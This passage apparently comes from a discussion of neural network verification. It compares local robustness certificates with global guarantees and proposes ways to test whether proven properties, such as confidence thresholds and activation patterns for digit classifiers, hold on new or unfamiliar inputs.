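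Much of the disagreement is about which failures matter. A certificate on each input is enough if the concern is an attacker who makes small changes, and covering the space between data points then adds little. But certificates for small balls around known data give no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures from a new camera.

Researchers could measure how far local robustness helps with unfamiliar inputs by taking networks with similar ordinary accuracy but different certified accuracy and comparing their error rates on data collected later or elsewhere. If the networks with higher certified accuracy made fewer errors on that data, local robustness would be a useful proxy for reliability. If they did not, the critics' charge of overfitting would have much stronger support.

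Evaluations of global methods need to report the share of new inputs that the network classifies correctly with confidence above the proven κ, because a proof for κ = 0.99 protects few real inputs if the network is seldom that confident. This share could be compared directly with certified accuracy.

Activation patterns still need a test that attacks the specification itself by searching for images that match the proven pattern for 1 but that people read as a 7. If such images are easy to find, the pattern describes the network rather than the digit. People would have to judge the images, because the vote among networks missed more than half of the false positives that a person found.
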